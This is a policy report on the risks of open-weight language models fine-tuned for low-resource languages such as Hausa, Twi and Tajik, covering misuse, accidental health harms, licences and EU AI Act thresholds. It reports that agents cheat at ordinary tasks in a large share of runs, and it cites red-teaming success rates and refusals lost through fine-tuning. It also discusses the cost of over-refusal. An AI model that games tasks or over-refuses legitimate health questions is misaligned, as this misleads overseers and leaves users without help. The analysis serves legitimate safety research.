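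Evidence from these strong models has weakened one of the framework's early conclusions. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models to find software flaws automatically. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM 5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. Although this was a research test and not a crime, it makes a low estimate of the extra risk harder to defend for the strongest open models.

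Small local derivatives differ greatly in size from Ergo, which has about 1.1 trillion parameters, roughly 90 times as many as the smaller Soro model for Tajik. The most relevant test of a less powerful model is in OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, from August 2025. The company fine-tuned its open model gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model was still less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the company's threshold for high risk. It might have slightly increased the biological capability available from open models.

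This comparison assumed that someone would remove the refusals, so losing them by accident during language training would add little to the risk OpenAI accepted when it released the weights. But the test is more than a year old, and newer small models may be more capable.

One objection to comparing each release with what is already available is that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one, even if none looks important at the time. This is a serious problem for developers who release the most capable open models. It applies much less to a Tajik school model, which doesn't extend what the best open models can do. The extra risk of skilled misuse should stay very small as long as derivatives remain weaker than other models that anyone can download.

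### Fraud and incitement in a local language

A scammer who needs fluent Twi can't rely on the strongest open model if it writes Twi poorly. A locally adapted model may be the first downloadable one that writes the language convincingly, which makes this case more like the fake images than the software flaws.

Fluency probably matters more than lost refusals here. A request for a polite message from a bank, or for an angry post about a politician, often looks legitimate, so even a model that reliably refuses harmful requests may write it. Refusals probably matter more for open incitement, such as a call to attack an ethnic group.

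How much money a model saves a fraud group depends on how much of the group's cost is writing. Suppose a group sends 1,000 personalised messages. At three minutes each, writing them takes 50 hours, or $100 at $2 an hour, and a model cuts that to almost nothing. If phone numbers and moving the money cost another $900, the operation becomes about 10% cheaper. In a scam that needs weeks of conversation with each victim, writing could be most of the cost and the saving much larger. A group that doesn't speak the language saves the most, since it would otherwise have to hire someone who does.

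Existing defences may also be weaker in these languages. Kapoor and colleagues point out that email filters can catch a phishing message whether a person or a model wrote it, but this helps only if the filter works in the language of the message. OpenAI's moderation service flagged none of the harmful Burmese prompts in SEA-SafeguardBench. The provider of a hosted model can suspend a scammer's account, but the original developer of an open model can't see or stop what someone does with a copy on a laptop.

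However, GPT-4o Mini's results in the Nigerian study show that people could already get harmful Yoruba text from a hosted service, so hosted models are not a strict baseline. A fluent writer could also produce such text without a model.

The extra risk is probably small in Indonesian, which many large models write well, and larger in languages where the adapted model clearly writes better than any other available model. This judgement is based on tests and reasoning about costs, not on documented fraud campaigns. Tracing fraudulent messages to a particular model would provide stronger evidence, but this is difficult when the sender ran the model on their own computer.

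### Accidental harm to ordinary users

People who ask a school or clinic chatbot for help aren't looking for a model with weak refusals, so the existence of more dangerous models elsewhere doesn't reduce the harm of a bad answer.

In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B Model and Safety Alignment Issues in a Low-Resource Language*, Inuwa-Dutse (2025) tested the smaller gpt-oss model in Hausa. He asked about the health benefits of two products sold locally, an insecticide called *fiya-fiya* and a rat poison called *shinkafar bera*. The model described both as good for people.

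Inuwa-Dutse used OpenAI's model as released, through its official web page, rather than a local fine-tune. The study is therefore evidence about what Hausa speakers may get when nobody adapts a model for them. The review by Lemofouet and colleagues mentions "an LLM deployed in Hausa", which could suggest that someone had adapted it.

The printed answers suggest that the model failed because it didn't know some of the words. It mistook *fiya-fiya* for the leaves of the moringa tree and *shinkafar bera* for a locust, then described the benefits of eating them. It also gave sowing dates for spaghetti. General training in refusing harmful requests probably wouldn't have prevented the answers about poison, because the model didn't recognize either name as a poison.

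The study doesn't show how often such errors occur. Inuwa-Dutse wrote adversarial prompts by hand and didn't report a failure rate over a fixed set of prompts or a comparison with English. His questions about the two products also assumed that they had health benefits. In his survey of 61 people, 98% recognised the products as toxic and the rest did not know them. Most adults would therefore probably have rejected this advice, but a wrong dose of a child's medicine would be much harder to spot.

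Local training could reduce such errors or make them more dangerous. A model trained on enough Hausa text might learn the names of common poisons, but it might also write its remaining wrong answers in better Hausa, making them more convincing. Safety examples translated from English are unlikely to mention either product. Lemofouet and colleagues give a similar warning about their own Hausa safety data, which they translated and adapted from an English set.

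Lost refusals matter more directly when a user asks for help with self-harm. After fine-tuning a model for another language, a team can't assume that its original protections for these users remain.

#### What would people use instead?

A local model's effect depends on what it replaces. In this invented example, people ask 10,000 health questions, and the local model gives a dangerously wrong answer to 2% of them:

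| Source of advice | Dangerous errors | Effect of switching to the local model |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 20 | 180 more |
| Safer hosted model | 100 | 100 more |
| Local model | 200 | – |
| Unadapted open-weight model | 300 | 100 fewer |
| Neighbours and shopkeepers | 500 | 300 fewer |

The same chatbot is a clear improvement for a village without a clinic and a danger to people who would otherwise see a nurse. A team needs to find out which group its users belong to and whether the chatbot would lead some of them to put off seeking care.

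The comparison with a hosted model has to be in the users' language. Gemini 2.0 Flash was much safer in Yoruba than GPT-4o Mini, so an adapted model could easily be less safe than Gemini but safer than GPT-4o Mini. A school without internet access cannot use a hosted model at all. Even where both are available, a model on local hardware keeps sensitive data away from an outside company, as Kapoor and colleagues note, which matters particularly in health care.

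Small locally adapted models could seriously increase the risk of accidental harm where they are untested and replace a safer service or a trained professional, but they could reduce it where the alternative is a model that doesn't recognize local words for hazards such as rat poison.

### What incident records can show

Public databases of AI incidents can show that a kind of harm has happened, but they are poor evidence that it is rare. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analyses 1,331 reported incidents involving children from three databases. It establishes that harm to children is a real concern for anyone who puts a chatbot in schools. But the researchers did not record each incident's country or region, or who built and deployed the system, so the total doesn't show how many incidents involved locally adapted models.

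The researchers also warn that slow harms, such as emotional dependence, rarely produce a single event that someone can report. Because one product can generate many reports, 1,331 is not a count of separate failures.

Language makes the records still less complete. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that the reports in the AI Incident Database come almost entirely from English-language media. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), an incident has to pass six filters to enter a public database:

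- The harm is detectable.
- Someone recognises it as an AI failure.
- A record of it survives.
- The record reaches someone who reports it.
- The database picks up the report.
- The report fits the database's definition of an incident.

A lower chance of passing each filter compounds across all six. Suppose an incident has an 80% chance of passing each filter if it occurs in English, and a 40% chance if it occurs in a low-resource language. About 26% of the English incidents would then reach the database (0.8⁶), compared with 0.4% of those in the other language (0.4⁶). If a search found no incidents, up to about 10 could still have occurred in English and up to about 730 in the other language, at 95% confidence. These percentages are invented, but they show why finding no incidents would be weak evidence that a Twi or Tajik chatbot is safe.

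When an incident involves a derivative model, a parent may know only the chatbot's name, and a journalist may not know which upstream model it is based on. Even a well-reported incident might therefore not help other teams that adapted the same upstream model.

Public safety testing doesn't fill this gap either. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the testing company Gray Swan in December 2026, covers 78 frontier model releases, and none of its nine risk areas is about language. In the company's November red-teaming contest, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest of 24 models to break, with 11.4% of attempts succeeding. AI Singapore built SEA-LION v4.8 on earlier Nemotron models, so results like this could help a regional developer choose a base model, but they don't measure the safety of the adapted model.

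The tracker also gives no simple ranking of open and closed models. On its test of how often AI agents cheat at ordinary tasks, four open-weight models cheated in 16.6–44.1% of runs (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Two closed models cheated more often, in 50.9% and 62.8% of runs.

### The cost of caution

A model that refuses too much also harms its users. Suppose a health service receives 10,000 questions, of which 50 are harmful requests. Stricter safety training reduces the share of those requests that get harmful answers from 15% to 3%, which prevents about six harmful answers. If 5% of the harmless questions concern sensitive subjects such as overdoses, and the stricter model refuses an extra 20% of those, about 100 legitimate questions go unanswered.

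Whether that exchange is good depends on what the answers contain. Six sets of instructions for self-harm would outweigh much inconvenience, but six insulting jokes would not outweigh leaving 100 parents unable to find out whether a dose was dangerous. The extra 20% is about the average change in the Qwen derivatives that Han and Takahashi tested.

Safety training can also make a model less fluent in a language it knows poorly. Lemofouet and colleagues suggest that larger models might keep more of their Hausa fluency during preference training than the 7-billion-parameter model they used. If so, a small team using that method may have to choose between stronger refusals and clearer answers.

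Discouraging adaptation altogether would give up larger benefits. Kapoor and colleagues count better performance in different languages among the advantages of open models. They also value that open weights let people other than the original developer decide what behaviour is acceptable. In their marginal-risk framework, they don't weigh these benefits against the risks or account for what is lost when a model isn't released. Showing that a derivative adds some risk therefore doesn't show that a team should withhold it.

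Avoiding local adaptation may be no safer. If a team decided not to build a Hausa health model because fine-tuning might weaken refusals, some people who would have used it would turn to unadapted models, including ones that wrongly label local poisons as food.

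## What do upstream developers and laws require of those who adapt a model?

Upstream developers mostly advise, rather than require, local teams to make their adapted models safe. None of the licences compared here requires a team to test refusals after fine-tuning. European Union law imposes duties on anyone who uses enough computing to modify a general-purpose model, but regional projects fall far below the threshold. Rules about the finished service are more likely to affect a school or clinic.

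### What the licences require

A licence is binding, and a team that breaks it can lose the right to use the model. A model card describes the model, and its safety recommendations are usually advice. The table covers model versions that local teams have adapted or could adapt.

| Model | Licence | Main conditions for a derivative model | What the developer supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Meta's own | Pass on the licence, credit Llama, follow the acceptable use policy | Base and chat models, Llama Guard |
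| Gemma 3 | Google's own | Pass on Google's list of prohibited uses | Base and chat models, ShieldGemma |
| Qwen3 | Apache 2.0 | Keep the licence and notices | Base models in most sizes, chat models, Qwen3Guard |
| gpt-oss | Apache 2.0 | Keep the licence and notices | Chat models only |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | NVIDIA's own | Keep the licence and notices | Base and chat models, most of the training data |
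| Aya 23 | Creative Commons, non-commercial | Credit the developer, no commercial use | Chat models, red-teaming prompts |

The versions a developer releases (last column) affect safety more than the licence does. OpenAI released no base model for gpt-oss, so a team has to start from a chat model, and fine-tuning could weaken its refusals. A team that wants to merge an upstream chat model back in after language training needs both the base and chat versions, which rules out gpt-oss and Aya 23.

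#### Llama: responsibility without a test

Llama 3.1 supports eight languages, and Meta has not safety-tuned it for others (Meta, 2024). Under Meta's guidance, developers may fine-tune the model for more languages if they follow the licence and the acceptable use policy, and they are then responsible for making its use in those languages safe.

The wording is softer in Meta's *Llama 3.2 1B* (2024), the card for a model that a small team could afford to train. Developers are "always expected to ensure" that deployments are safe, including those in additional languages. The supported languages are English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. For Llama 4, Meta extended the list to 12 languages but pretrained the model on text in 200. A model can therefore write in many languages its developer doesn't list as supported, and Meta again leaves safety in those languages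 to whoever uses them.

Meta doesn't define "safe" in these statements or specify a test or an acceptable failure rate. Its detailed conditions for derivative models are mainly about credit. The licence requires anyone who distributes one to pass on the agreement, display "Built with Llama" and start the model's name with "Llama". A team could meet these conditions with a model that had accidentally lost most of its refusals.

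Meta recommends, but does not require, that teams write their own model cards. It also offers Llama Guard 3 as an optional tool, with instructions for tuning it on a team's own data. Tuning could be worthwhile because Llama Guard misses many more harmful answers in Burmese than in English. But the team would first need labelled examples in its language, which are scarce for the same reason that safety training data is.

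#### Nemotron: more data, but safety examples probably in English

NVIDIA gives those who adapt its models an unusual amount of material. It released the base and chat versions of the model described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), along with the training recipe and most of the data. A more recent release, made with the Indian university IIT Madras, adds about 2.83 trillion tokens of synthetic text in 22 Indic languages, far more plain text than most local teams could collect.

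The model card lists English, French, German, Italian, Japanese and Spanish as supported languages. Post-training used 16.2 million English examples and 252,000 in each of the other five languages. NVIDIA describes the non-English examples as reasoning and translation tasks, so the safety examples were probably in English. Thai is the only Southeast Asian language among the 19 non-English languages in the pretraining data. AI Singapore, which built SEA-LION v4.8 on this model family, could therefore expect little existing safety training in the languages it was adding.

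NVIDIA calls trustworthy AI "a shared responsibility". It tells developers to test fine-tuned models on data from their own use case and advises them not to circumvent a guardrail without adding a similar one.

An older NVIDIA licence apparently made that last point binding. According to a comparison posted on Reddit by __JockY__, developers automatically lost their rights under that licence if they made a guardrail less effective, and the Nemotron licence has no such clause. Read literally, the old clause might have applied to a team whose language training weakened refusals by accident. It would also have given that team a reason not to measure the change in refusals, or at least not to publish the results.

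#### Gemma, Qwen, gpt-oss and Aya

Google states in the Gemma 3 model card that its safety evaluations used only English prompts, although it trained the model on more than 140 languages. The Gemma licence requires anyone who distributes a derivative to pass on Google's list of prohibited uses. The list restricts how people use the model but doesn't set a standard for how often the model must refuse.

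Qwen3 and gpt-oss use Apache 2.0, a general software licence with no safety conditions. However, OpenAI warns that developers may have to add their own safeguards, because the downloaded weights lack protections that its hosted services have. Aya 23 has the most restrictive licence of the six for a start-up because it excludes commercial use, but that restriction does not address safety either. The public Aya red-teaming prompts are more useful to a multilingual team than any clause in the other licences.

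### When does a team become the provider under EU law?

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties for general-purpose AI models on the provider, the organisation that develops a model and places it on the EU market under its own name. The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most advanced models).

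As an indicative test, the Commission uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in training. The modifier becomes the provider if

compute for the modification > ⅓ × compute for the original model

If a team doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is fixed at a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk.

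The rule applies to models placed on the EU market, wherever the team is based. Uploading a model to a public repository as part of a commercial activity may count as placing it on that market if people in the EU can download it, even when the model is free. The rule doesn't cover a Tajik model that stays on school computers in Tajikistan.

A company can also become the provider without training the model. This happens if the original developer releases the model outside the EU and clearly excludes the EU market, and the company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU.

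#### A worked example: SEA-LION v4.8

The smaller SEA-LION v4.8 model started from the Nemotron 3 Nano base model, which NVIDIA pretrained on 25 trillion tokens. AI Singapore continued the pretraining on 150 billion. A standard estimate of training compute is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens

Nemotron uses only about 3.2 billion of its 31.6 billion parameters for each token, so the original pretraining took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations and the continued pretraining about 2.9 × 10²¹. The parameters cancel out when one figure is divided by the other:

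150 billion ÷ 25 trillion = 0.6%

AI Singapore would have needed about 8.3 trillion tokens to reach one-third, some 56 times as many as it used. Its later post-training took about a quarter as many processor-hours as the continued pretraining, including time on the processors that generated and scored replies. Counting all those hours at the same rate as the pretraining raises the total to roughly 0.7%, still far below one-third.

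The fixed threshold is about 3.3 × 10²² operations for ordinary models. It would apply only if the original compute were unknown, but it gives a common scale for comparing regional projects:

| Continued pretraining | Tokens | Estimated operations | Share of the fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soro, 12 billion parameters | 1.9 billion | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.4% |
| SEA-LION v4.8, 120 billion | 33.5 billion | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 7% |
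| SEA-LION v4.8, 30 billion | 150 billion | 2.9 × 10²¹ | 9% |
| SEA-LION v3, 8 billion | 200 billion | 9.6 × 10²¹ | 29% |

The estimate for Soro is slightly too high because LoRA needs fewer operations per token than full training. None of the four projects would cross even this threshold. The Commission expects few modifications to qualify at present and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

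The compute used to adapt a model is a reasonable proxy for how much its general ability changes, but a poor one for how much its refusals change. A team could use a third of the original training compute without affecting refusals, or remove most of them with a tiny fraction of that compute. In the nine-language experiment, fine-tuning on 1,000 harmless examples was enough to more than double Gemma-3-1B's compliance with harmful English prompts. Merging models can also change refusals with almost no compute.

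#### What a provider would have to do

A modifier that crosses the threshold must document the modification for regulators, give documentation to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the new training data. One based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. These duties cover only what the modifier changed.

Safety evaluation is compulsory only for models with systemic risk, whose providers must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. For other models, the documentation includes the results of any evaluation performed, but the provider can meet these duties without testing whether the model refuses a harmful request in Irish.

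Open-source developers do not have to meet the two documentation duties or appoint a representative if their model has no systemic risk and they publish its weights and basic information under a free licence. They must still have a copyright policy and provide a data summary.

This exemption removes information that local teams need. Without the exemption, an upstream developer would have to explain the model's capabilities and limitations to companies building on it, and that could include the languages its safety training covered. The rationale is that open models are already transparent. But the Commission keeps the copyright duties for open models because publishing weights doesn't necessarily reveal the training data. Weights don't reveal the safety training either, so a team can't tell from them which languages the developer tested.

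The exemption may also discourage safety conditions in licences. To qualify, a licence must allow use without restrictions except those on attribution and on sharing under similar terms. Llama's licence probably doesn't qualify because of its acceptable use policy. A licence that required anyone adapting the model to test refusals before deployment probably wouldn't either, so a developer that added such a clause could lose the exemption and face extra paperwork.

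#### Where enforcement stands in December 2026

The duties on providers have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can now inspect models, restrict market access and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

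The one-third threshold is less certain than these dates. The European Commission's *General FAQ* repeats it and says that most fine-tuning will fall outside the rules, but adds that the guidelines are not legally binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has also reserved the right to change its approach as people use more compute to modify models.

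### Rules on the finished service

A team that is not covered by the rules on models may still have duties for the service it builds. In the EU, it must inform users of a new chatbot that they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. Stricter rules on risk management, testing and human oversight will cover "high-risk" uses, including some in education.

Lawmakers have postponed those stricter rules. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as education and employment, and 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products. The Commission's draft guidance treats a provider as intending high-risk uses if it describes a system as suitable for almost anything and does not exclude them. An Irish-language tutor that only explains fractions might avoid the high-risk rules, while one that also grades pupils probably would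 not. Its developer should therefore write down what the tutor is for before deciding how to test it.

This approach suits accidental harm better than a compute threshold, because a wrong answer about medicine is equally dangerous however little computing went into the model. But it covers only the uses the law lists, so a general chatbot that people happen to ask about overdoses could fall outside it.

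#### Outside Europe

Laws differ widely among countries where teams build regional models. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in effect since January 2026, covers companies that build services on someone else's model as well as those that develop models, so it can apply to local deployers. Companies must disclose when their services use generative AI, and they must provide risk management and human oversight for "high-impact" uses, including some in health care. Additional safety duties apply to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, about 10,000 times what SEA-LION v3 used for its continued pretraining.

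Vietnam's AI law, which took effect in March 2026, sorts systems by risk and counts people who fine-tune models as developers. It therefore covers fine-tuning more directly than the EU rule, under which a fine-tuning team usually has no duties for the model itself.

At the start of 2026, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria had no comprehensive AI law in force, though all four had passed data protection laws. Those laws can restrict training on patients' messages or require a clinic to protect its chat logs, but they don't require a model to refuse dangerous requests. General consumer and medical law may apply after someone is hurt, which is too late to help a team decide what to test beforehand.

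### Who should be responsible?

Meta argues that adapters should be responsible because they design the final product. Its *Responsible Use Guide* describes Llama as one part of a larger system that puts the developer "in the driver seat". The upstream company doesn't know whether a team is building a grammar tutor or a suicide helpline, and it can't see or update the copies people have downloaded. The European Commission accepts a version of this argument for large modifications of the most advanced models because, in its view, the original provider can't foresee how those modifications will change systemic risk.

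The argument is weaker for lost refusals. Researchers have known since 2023 that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, even if an upstream developer can't predict what will happen to a particular Hausa health model. Meta also expects and explicitly permits people to fine-tune its models for new languages. A developer that invites a kind of modification can reasonably study its usual effects.

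Before release, an upstream developer could fine-tune its own model on harmless data in several languages and publish the refusal rates before and after. Hawkins and colleagues did this for six small models, so a large company could certainly do this too. The main objection is that the results vary with the language, data and training settings, so a good result in Portuguese might wrongly reassure a team working in Twi. The figures would be most useful for showing which models lose refusals easily.

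A stricter proposal would make upstream developers responsible for safety in every language their models can write. This would place the duty on the companies with the money and the safety data. But for languages with almost no text, they would have to find native speakers and learn local hazards, which local teams can do better. They might also respond by training on fewer languages or by not releasing weights. Even a duty limited to officially supported languages would give them a reason to support fewer languages.

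#### Can local teams afford the tests?

Whether a team can afford safety testing depends on the size of the project. The health chatbot test described earlier would cost roughly $2,800 to $8,100 if a team hired people for all the work. Continued pretraining for the smaller SEA-LION v4.8 took 3,655 processor-hours, which would cost about $11,000 at an assumed $3 per processor-hour, before staff and failed experiments. A safety test would add noticeably to that cost, but a national programme could afford it. Soro's training took at most about 410 processor-hours, or $1,200 at the same price, so the test could cost two to seven times as much as the training.

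A law that required the same test of everyone would therefore be hardest on the projects with the smallest budgets, which often serve the languages with the fewest alternatives. Some teams would give up, leaving their users with unadapted models. Exempting small teams entirely would also be risky, because a small team can still put a chatbot in 100 schools. It would be fairer to base the duty to test on the number of users and the seriousness of the subject than on the developer's size or compute.

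#### Proposals to divide the work

Partnership on AI, an American nonprofit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, published guidance in 2024 that divides responsibility by assigning different safeguards to those who release, adapt and host open models and those who build applications with them. In its guidance on generative AI from the same year, the US standards agency NIST recommends reassessing a model's risks after fine-tuning. The evidence supports this advice, because a fine-tuned model's refusals are hard to predict from the original's.

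Both sets of guidance give a useful outline to teams that already want to test their models, but they are voluntary, so other teams can ignore them. Neither provides the native speakers or the money that testing requires. Upstream developers can also endorse such guidance easily, because "shared responsibility" doesn't specify how much of the responsibility is theirs.

Responsibilities could be divided more concretely according to what each side already has. Upstream developers could publish refusal rates by language and safety examples for teams to translate, while local teams could test the finished model on the harms they know. NVIDIA already releases some safety data, so sharing examples is feasible. Developers would have to keep the training examples they share separate from any test prompts.

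Buyers can require a safety test in their contracts without a new law. An education ministry's contract for a school chatbot could set a minimum share of safe answers, as Singapore's Litmus service does, and the ministry could pay for the native speakers' time. Such a contract would not cover free models that people download themselves, and the ministry might choose a test that its preferred supplier can pass. But the cost would fall on the ministry, which decides how many children will use the model.
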